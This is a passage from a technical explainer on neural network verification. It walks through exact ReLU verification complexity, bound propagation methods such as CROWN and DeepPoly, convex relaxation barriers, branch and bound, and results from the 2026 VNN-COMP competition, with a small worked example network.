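Having few inputs makes exact verification only somewhat easier. If a network has d inputs and h hidden layers with at most n neurons each, a verifier can list all of its linear regions and check each one in roughly n^(h·d) steps. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is about 10⁴ steps for two inputs but 10²⁰ for ten. Froese and colleagues showed that standard assumptions rule out a method whose time grows like 2^d · n³, where extra inputs would multiply the time without raising the power of n. They also showed that listing the regions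 is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. In the version of their work extended in 2026, they proved that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single input if the network can be arbitrarily deep, because each layer can fold the input line again and each fold can double the number of linear pieces.

All of this hardness comes from the ReLUs. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), a network without them computes a single linear formula, so one linear program settles the specification. The same study finds that if the weights are known only to within a tolerance, however tight, the problem even without ReLUs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply each other.

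Exact verification stays hard even when a network's weights are slightly disturbed at random, as Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The simplex method, by contrast, is slow on some contrived problems but fast on average once random noise is added to them. Soltanalian's encoding of 3-SAT uses four ReLUs per clause, and every true clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 in his encoding never lowers the output, so the largest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

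He then uses a known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The difference in the network's output between these two kinds of formula grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The total effect of random noise on the weights also grows in proportion to m, but when the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2048, the probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network disturbed in this way. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

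### Why many real cases are easy

Networks built from logic puzzles are chosen to be hard to verify, but in a trained network, a small input box may keep most neurons always on or always off. In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are never negative in the box of radius 0.25 around (0.5, 0), so both neurons stay on and y = 2·x1. A single linear program then shows that y is at most 1.5, so specification B holds.

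Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in five classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. Some of the networks were trained on attacked images (adversarial training), and others were trained to minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case error (certified training).

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Time per image (average) |
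|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Two hidden layers | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 seconds |
| One hidden layer | Certified | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

The slowest network to verify has only 500 ReLUs, about a hundredth as many as the largest. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with certified training took about a fortieth of the time to verify. The number of unstable neurons explains these times much better than the total number of neurons does.

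It does not explain them completely, because even 121 unstable neurons allow up to 2.7 × 10³⁶ patterns. For the small network with certified training, the solver examined fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image on average, and none for at least half of the images, because the inequalities alone were usually tight enough to settle the question. Tjeng and colleagues could therefore determine this network's certified accuracy exactly. The network misclassifies 4.38% of the test images, either as they are or after a permitted change, and is provably correct and robust on the other 95.62%. A strong attack had found failures on only 4.11%.

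The difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes a specification harder to verify without changing whether it is true. Ladner and colleagues include Relusplitter's output among the competition's benchmarks.

Certified training does not make every case easy either. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers trained with recent certified methods. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or 5%, and on 14% for the worst network.

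## What is lost when exact search is replaced by bounds?

A verifier can avoid the case analysis by computing limits on the network's values, layer by layer. This method, bound propagation, replaces up to 2^k linear programs with a fixed amount of arithmetic. The limits are always valid but may be wider than the true range, so a verifier that relies on them alone is incomplete.

### Interval propagation

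The simplest bounding method computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the example network, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, both values lie between 0 and 2, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 4. Specification A allows outputs up to 2.5. It holds, because the true maximum is 2, but the method returns "unknown" because its upper limit of 4 exceeds 2.5.

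The limit is too high because interval propagation treats the two neurons as independent. The first neuron outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no input makes both output 2.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a centre μ and a half-width r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

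centre = W·μ + b

half-width = |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then turns any negative end of a range into zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, so it is affordable for any network that is affordable to run.

The errors can grow quickly with depth. Suppose x1 and x2 have equally wide ranges. One layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with biases large enough to keep the ReLUs on, and the next computes the sum and difference of these. Apart from constants, the results are 2·x1 and 2·x2, so the true ranges are twice as wide as the input ranges. Interval propagation gives ranges four times as wide as the input ranges. After ten such pairs of layers, its ranges are 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

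Gowal and colleagues avoid one of these errors at the output of a classifier by computing bounds on the difference between class scores directly. Suppose two neurons have values h1 and h2 between 0 and 2, and the class scores are h1 + h2 and h1. The scores separately range from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 2, so judging by these ranges alone, the first score could be as much as 2 lower than the second. But the difference between them is h2, which is never negative, so bounding it directly proves that the first score is never lower than the second.

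### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation is tighter because it tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Two well-known versions, DeepPoly and CROWN, enclose each activation function between two straight lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

Let z be a neuron's input, with lower limit l and upper limit u. If the neuron is always on or always off, a single line describes it exactly. If it is unstable, the two lines are

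α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, 0 at l and u at u. The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Here is the calculation for the example network's upper limit:

1. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1.
2. Therefore ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.
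3. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ x1 + 2, because x2 cancels out.
4. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

Interval propagation misses this cancellation, which is why its limit is 4.

In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards, a procedure known as back-substitution. At each ReLU layer, it replaces every neuron by one of its two lines. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line if the neuron's weight in the current expression is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes each neuron's input in terms of the previous layer and repeats the process, until the expression contains only the network's inputs. The largest value of such an expression a·x + b over a box with centre c and half-width ε is

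a·c + ε·(|a1| + |a2| + …) + b

For x1 + 2 over the square, this is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

The lower limit on y depends on the slope α. If both neurons use the same α, their lower lines add up to 2α·x1, whose smallest value is −2α. A slope of 1 gives a lower limit of −2, a slope of 0.5 gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives the true minimum of 0. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used the slope of the upper line, which is 0.5 here. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each neuron, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues found that this increased certified radii by up to 26% over Fast-Lin.

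A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes automatically. It computes how the final limit changes with each α, adjusts every α slightly to improve the limit, and repeats. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time without losing soundness. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN also tunes the slopes used to compute the limits l and u of the inner neurons. Tuning cannot lower the example network's upper limit of 3, because its calculation uses only upper lines.

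Straight lines can also enclose curved activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Exact ReLU verification searches over on/off patterns, which these functions don't have, so bound propagation can handle networks that the exact methods cannot.

The extra precision takes more computation because the lines for a layer depend on the limits l and u of its neurons, so the verifier has to run back-substitution from every layer, not only from the output. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives DeepPoly's running time for n layers of up to N neurons as proportional to n²·N³. Interval propagation takes time proportional to n·N². Doubling the width of every layer therefore multiplies the work by eight for DeepPoly and by four for intervals, while doubling the number of layers multiplies it by four and two, respectively.

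Bounds are particularly slow to compute for convolutional image networks. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains that DeepPoly has to work backwards from the inner layers as well as the last one, and the inner layers can have orders of magnitude more neurons. Ordinary training works backwards only from the last layer, which is usually small. In 2018, CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, but in 2021 DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse a single image on ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers.

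A verifier can save time by stopping back-substitution early. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) tests versions of DeepPoly that go back only p layers and then substitute the numerical bounds already known there. Each additional layer tightens the result but increases the running time.

### False alarms and understated radii

The same methods can certify a radius around the origin for specification B, which limits y to 1.5. Within distance r of the origin, both neurons' inputs lie between −2r and 2r. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of 4r on y. Linear bounds give x1 + 2r, which is at most 3r. The true maximum is 2r. Setting 4r, 3r and 2r each equal to 1.5 gives the radii in the table.

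| Method | Upper limit on y in the square | Answer on specification A | Certified radius for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | Holds | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds | 3 | Unknown | 0.5 |
| Intervals | 4 | Unknown | 0.375 |

All three radii are sound, but the smaller ones understate the network's robustness. The loss is greater when measured by area. The certified box covers 56% of the square with the exact method, 25% with linear bounds and 14% with intervals.

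The "unknown" on specification A is a false alarm, because the network complies. Linear bounds also return "unknown" on specification B over the whole square, but the network does violate B. The computed limit is 3 in both cases, so we can't tell from it which alarm is false. An attack can settle B by finding a counterexample such as (1, 0), but A has no counterexample, so settling it requires a proof.

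### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines cannot remove this false alarm. Replacing a ReLU with lines is a relaxation, meaning it allows all the true values and some impossible ones. Linear constraints always describe a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The smallest convex region containing the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

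A linear program can apply the triangles of all the neurons at once. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that its result is the best achievable by a large family of methods that relax each neuron separately. This family includes CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods that had seemed different because they use the problem's dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions bound the optimal value of the first.

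In the example network, both neurons receive 1 and output 1 on the input (1, 0), but the triangles allow each to output up to 1.5, the value of the upper line z/2 + 1 at z = 1. The outputs can then add up to 3, so no method in this family can prove an upper bound below 3 on their sum.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of the barrier on trained networks. They solved a linear program for every neuron, using a cluster of 1,000 computing nodes and more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some of their results for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each percentage is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after a permitted change. The attack gives a lower limit on this share, the two relaxations give upper limits, and the exact solver gives both.

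| Training and permitted pixel change | Attack | Exact solver, one hour per image | Best separate relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved that at most 34.37% of test images fail, but the best separate relaxation could not rule out failure on 61.59%. The relaxation therefore raised false alarms on at least 27% of the test images. Certified training reduced the false alarms to under 3%, because it adapts the network to a particular relaxation.

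They also compared certified radii with the smallest successful changes an attack found on ten images from each of two data sets. On the digits, the radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's changes for networks given ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for those given certified training. The relaxation may not explain the whole gap, since the attack may have missed smaller successful changes.

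Salman and colleagues suggest three sources of lost precision. Each unstable neuron adds some error. The limits l and u come from separate calculations for each neuron, which ignore how the neurons in a layer vary together. Loose limits in early layers also produce larger triangles in later ones, so the error accumulates with depth.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Getting past the barrier requires constraints with more information. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but it relates the neuron's output to the individual inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. This is enough for the example network. Since x1 is at most 1,

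ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Adding these gives y ≤ 2, which proves specification A. But a neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to search for the few that help.

Other methods constrain several neurons' outputs jointly. For the example network, the ideal joint constraint is h1 + h2 ≤ 2, where h1 and h2 are the two neurons' outputs. But y is h1 + h2, so finding this constraint means solving the original problem. Computing the tightest possible relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying it, as the 2020 study points out. Practical methods therefore apply joint constraints to small groups of neurons.

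Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select only a few neurons for joint constraints and relax the rest separately. They choose the neurons whose separate relaxations seem to loosen the bounds the most, using scoring rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. They added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on local robustness for fully connected digit classifiers. The new version solved 49% more problems than the basic one and took 17% less time.

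Joint constraints cannot remove every false alarm, however much computing power is available. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and a computer has checked their proofs in the formal language Lean. One of their examples is a network whose first part computes two values, u1 and u2:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

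u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

Over the usual square, the pair (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1), the point halfway between them. The second part of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur but would be 0 at (1, 1).

A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must contain the point halfway between them. Even the tightest joint relaxation of each layer therefore allows (1, 1), so the lower bound on the output is at most 0 instead of 1. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

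Constraints that span several layers can fix the problem in this example, but not in every network. Mao and colleagues showed that a relaxation can still fail when each constraint spans 90% of the layers, or any other fixed share below 100%. Their proof inserts layers that copy their inputs between two parts of the network, until no constraint covers both parts. They call this limit the universal convex barrier.

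Joint relaxation can still greatly reduce the work of a verifier that also uses splitting. Mao and colleagues consider a network that outputs the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. With two numbers, the network is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5, while a constraint that includes x2 gives the exact limit, 1. For d numbers, a search that relaxes neurons separately may have to divide the problem into 2^(d−1) parts, which is 524,288 for 20 numbers. Their joint relaxation needs no splitting.

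### Branch and bound

Splitting restores the completeness that relaxation gives up. Branch and bound, which also drives mixed-integer solvers, alternates between computing limits and dividing the problem:

1. Compute limits on the output for the whole input set.
2. If the limits prove the specification, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, for example according to whether one unstable neuron is on or off.
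4. Compute new limits for each part, set aside the parts in which the specification holds, and keep splitting the others.

The search ends when no parts remain or when it finds a counterexample. For specification A, with linear bounds and the limit of 2.5, it proceeds as follows.

| Part of the square | Upper limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on the sign of x1 + x2 |
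| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | None, A holds |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on the sign of x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | None, A holds |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | None, A holds |

Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so the second neuron's upper line is precise enough. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the second neuron's loose upper line still gives a bound of 3. Splitting this part in two finishes the proof, with three parts in total.

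The method is complete because each split makes one neuron's relaxation exact. With k unstable neurons, the search reaches at most 2^k parts in which every neuron is fixed, and a linear program solves each one exactly.

A verifier can also split the input set. Boetius and colleagues describe a complete version that cuts boxes in half and uses only interval propagation. For the example network, the interval limit on a horizontal strip across the full width of the square is at most 2 plus the strip's height. Splitting the square into four strips of height 0.5 therefore gives a limit of 2.5 on each, just enough to prove A. Splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture just once would create 2^3072 parts.

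For larger inputs, verifiers usually split neurons. The choice of neuron matters because splitting one that barely affects the output creates two problems almost as hard as the original. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the ReLU and the lines that bound it, and notes that splitting the neuron removes this error. In the example network, both neurons have the same ranges and the same effect on y, so the order of splitting does not matter.

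### Carrying the conditions along

*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a split does not automatically improve linear bounds, because ordinary bound propagation does not use the conditions that define each part. In the part where both neurons are on, y = 2·x1. Bound propagation minimizes this expression over the whole square and gets −2, but the part contains no inputs with a negative x1, so the true minimum there is 0. The bound of −2 is worse than the lower bound obtained before the split with slopes of 0.

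β-CROWN corrects this by including the conditions in the expression. For this part, it computes

lower limit = smallest value over the square of 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

where β1 and β2 are any numbers of at least 0. Both brackets are positive or zero everywhere in the part, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the expression there, and the limit remains valid. With both multipliers at 0, the result is −2. With both at 1, everything cancels and the result is 0, the true minimum.

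The verifier tunes the β multipliers along with the α slopes, hence the name α,β-CROWN. It doesn't need a separate linear-programming solver for this, and the arithmetic is the same for every part, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that all actual inputs satisfy but some impossible points in the relaxation do not. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 limits the first neuron's output to 1 at the input (1, 0), which excludes the impossible value of 1.5. This inequality and its counterpart for the second neuron together prove specification A without any splits.

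Ladner and colleagues list two methods that add cutting planes to α,β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, makes it possible to include general cutting planes in bound propagation. BICCOS, from 2024, derives new ones from parts that the search has already settled. Suppose the search has shown that no violation occurs with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off. If a3 and a7 are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the rest of the search can use

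a3 + (1 − a7) ≤ 1

This excludes the settled combination everywhere, including in branches that have not yet split either neuron.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reuses the linear bounds as constraints. In the example network, the first calculation gave y ≤ x1 + 2. A violation of specification A needs y above 2.5, so it can occur only where x1 is above 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the square and repeat the calculation on what remains. In that region, both neurons' inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper lines add up to 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so the proof is complete after two rounds of bounds, without branching.

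GenBaB extends branching to curved activation functions, which have no on and off states, so that α,β-CROWN can also refine its limits for networks with sigmoids. BMiner, by Ren and colleagues, reduces the number of parts for which the verifier computes limits. It estimates from the improvement so far how many splits a branch will need, makes that many at once, and backtracks if it has made too many. The faster version of BMiner cut α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29% on five networks, although the slowest cases took up to 17% longer.

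### Complete in theory, incomplete on the clock

All these methods reduce the number of splits, but none removes the exponential worst case. If a verifier checks a thousand parts per second, the search takes 12 days when every branch needs 30 splits and 35 years when every branch needs 40.

A complete verifier therefore needs a time limit, and a search that reaches the limit is as inconclusive as an "unknown" from an incomplete verifier. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a timeout and an "unknown" both score zero points, while a correct proof or counterexample scores ten.

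Ren and colleagues' tests show that this limit can matter in a network with only 1,024 ReLUs. They ran α,β-CROWN on an eight-core machine and allowed 1,000 seconds per problem. It settled 93 of 100 problems on a digit classifier with 512 ReLUs, but only 53 (51 proofs and 2 counterexamples) on one with 1,024. The recorded search trees grew from 163 parts for the smaller network to 2,535 for the larger.

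Some of the 47 unsettled problems had real counterexamples. Oliva, a verifier that prioritizes finding counterexamples, found violations in 10 of the 100 problems on the larger network, so at least eight of the problems that α,β-CROWN left open had a counterexample that it did not reach in time. Oliva proved only 39 specifications on the same network, so in a fixed time, a search order that finds violations sooner can leave more true specifications unproved.

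The results of an interrupted search are still sound. The highest upper bound among all the parts, settled or unfinished, holds for the whole input set. If the search for specification A stops after its first split, it has proved only that y is at most 3 over the whole square, but it has proved A for the half where x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

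## How large are the networks that can be verified today?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters (weights and biases), and the winning tool proved all 18 specifications for that network. The same tool did not resolve 77 of 200 specifications on two networks with about 70,000 parameters each. A verifier's success therefore depends less on a network's size than on how many inputs can vary and how far, which operations the network uses, and how its developers trained it.

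### The rules of the competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of networks with specifications, and teams submit verifiers. Some people do both. The organisers run every verifier on rented machines, and each team picks one of three machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer virtual processors but include a graphics processor.

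A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track otherwise. Each problem, meaning one specification for one network, has its own time limit. The limits in a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, so a proposer can set six problems of one hour each or 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. In the regular track of 2026, the limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to about 20 minutes for the 138-million-parameter network.

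A tool gains ten points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. If two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" has to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add them up. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

### What the verifiers settled

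The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the four best tools.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems settled | Score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 1,725.5 |

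α,β-CROWN settled 93.8% of the problems, and on 13 of the 24 benchmarks it settled all of them. But the percentage depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern two sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. On the other 23 benchmarks together, its share was 90.9%.

Of the 209 problems the verifier did not settle, 205 come from seven image recognition benchmarks. For two of these, the proposers deliberately left out most of the easy cases by removing every image on which plain CROWN succeeds without splitting, so a result of 80% there does not mean that the verifier succeeds on 80% of ordinary images.

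Competitors also help choose the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, but it does not seem to have picked easy problems for itself, since those seven account for 147 of its tool's 209 failures. However, all teams may tune their tools to the benchmarks, while an engineer with a new network would first have to find good settings.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The next table lists ten of the regular benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest. The third column shows how many input values can vary, and the last shows how many problems α,β-CROWN settled.

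| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Two ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
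| ResNet for Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

The lattice networks show that parameter count can be a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Each one combines at most 64 linear functions of two inputs. The proposer wrote the largest as an ordinary fully connected network so that general-purpose verifiers could read it, which produced 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Five tools settled all 32 problems.

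Having few inputs also helps when verifying complicated networks. In the benchmark with road images, a generator takes five numbers, the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires this estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. Although the image has thousands of pixels, a verifier can split the box of five inputs into smaller boxes, as it does for ACAS Xu.

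VGG-16 is different because its input is a full photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Its 18 specifications range from letting one pixel change to letting all of them change. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Three of the proofs took about 18 minutes each, close to the time limit, while most of the others took less than 15 seconds. Vibecheck proved 16 specifications, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

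A problem can stay easy even when thousands of inputs vary, if they vary only slightly. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves. All 5,376 numbers in the image can change, and the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems. The camera moves very little, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, so most neurons are unlikely to switch on or off, just as both neurons of the example network stay on in a small enough box.

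The drone benchmark is the reverse case, with a tiny network and a demanding specification. The controller has to bring a drone back to a stable position. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy, and the verifier has to show that it keeps falling as the drone moves, throughout regions of positions and speeds. The network has 275 parameters, by far the fewest in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true specifications. Four tools proved at least 15 specifications for VGG-16, which has half a million times as many parameters.

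### Operations that resist bounding

The traffic-sign classifiers are binarized, like the networks in which Baluta and colleagues counted violations. Many of their neurons apply the sign function, which returns −1 or +1. A ReLU's output varies by at most as much as its input, so a small input range gives a small output range. But if a sign neuron's input can fall on either side of zero, even by a millionth, its output can be −1 or +1. The limits on its output therefore widen abruptly, and the wider limits carry into the next layer. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, but no tool proved any specification.

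Vision transformers are image classifiers built on attention, an operation that computes how strongly each part of the image should influence every other part. Attention multiplies computed values by one another and applies further curved functions, and each of these steps needs its own relaxation. The benchmark's two networks are narrow and shallow: one has two layers and the other has three. Both use a normalisation step that is easier to bound than the usual one. They correctly classify only about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

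Each colour value in these pictures can change by 1/255 of the full range (one brightness step). α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 specifications within the 100-second limit and neither proved nor disproved the rest. The proposers had already removed images on which an attack succeeded or a simple method was enough for a proof. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, in about one second each, and the organisers counted them as correct. But a benchmark with almost no known counterexamples can hardly reveal when a tool wrongly reports that a specification holds, so ACT's result is weaker evidence than the same score on a mixed benchmark would be.

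Verifiers can sometimes handle networks with curved functions. In a benchmark on electricity grids, the networks include sines, cosines, sigmoids and products because the specification depends on the physics of alternating current. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems.

Counterexamples are easier to find in large networks than proofs, because finding one does not require computing bounds. The extended track includes a network from the aerospace company Collins with 1.2 million inputs, eight times as many as VGG-16. Four tools settled all six of its problems, and every answer was "violated", so the benchmark shows that attacks work at this scale but provides no evidence about proofs.

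### What search adds to simple bounds

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, never splits a problem, so its results help to estimate how much of the winner's success comes from branch and bound. It first runs an attack to look for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes CROWN limits and then α-CROWN limits, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the specification. Its developer submitted it as a baseline, partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

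SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. It produced only 544 proofs, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The difference varies greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Digit classifier with slanted images | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
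| Aircraft taxiing controller | 14 | 59 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 26 | 194 |
| Object detector | 8 | 66 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 266 |

On the malware classifiers, search added at most one proof. On ACAS Xu, the simple method failed on more than half of the cases the winner proved, even though these networks have only 300 ReLUs.

The overall 27% figure understates what simple bounds can do, for three reasons. The first is that SuperSimple has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, including VGG-16 and the vision transformers. Counting only the other 16, on which α,β-CROWN produced 1,607 proofs, raises SuperSimple's share to 34%.

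The selection of images also affects the comparison. The result on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet is zero largely because the proposers had removed the cases that plain CROWN can prove. Without these two benchmarks, the comparison is 544 proofs to 1,341, or 41%.

The winner also had a hardware advantage, because SuperSimple ran on the machine without a graphics processor. The difference shows in SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, which also contains 14 specifications that hold. α,β-CROWN proved each of these in less than a second, while SuperSimple missed three and took between 37 and 60 seconds for most of the others. α,β-CROWN's proofs were so quick that they probably involved little or no search, so SuperSimple might have proved the missing three on a faster machine.

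Simple bounds therefore account for roughly a quarter to two fifths of the winner's proofs. The rest come from search, cutting planes, faster hardware and support for more kinds of network, and the competition does not separate these contributions. Running α,β-CROWN on the same machine with and without splitting would test the contribution of search directly.

### Training networks to be verifiable

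Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training uses a loss that also depends on the limits a verifier can prove.

Gowal and colleagues built such a loss from interval propagation. For each training image, they compute lower and upper bounds on each class score over all permitted changes. They then set the correct class's score to its lower bound and every other class's score to its upper bound, and compute the loss on these scores. If the correct class still scores highest, the network is provably robust to all permitted changes to that image.

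This loss is usually too pessimistic, while the loss at the worst input an attack finds can be too optimistic. MTL-IBP, the method behind the six networks in the competition's benchmark on certified training, combines the two:

loss = (1 − w)·(loss under attack) + w·(loss from intervals)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A larger w makes the network easier to verify, while a smaller one leaves it freer to fit the data.

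The example network shows how this changes what a network learns. Suppose training uses the largest output in the square as the loss. An attack finds an output of 2 and interval propagation gives an upper limit of 4, so with w = 0.1 the loss is 0.9·2 + 0.1·4 = 2.2. The network y = ReLU(2·x1) also has a true maximum of 2, but its interval limit is 2 as well, so its loss is only 2. Interval propagation alone can therefore prove that this second network meets specification A, which allows outputs up to 2.5.

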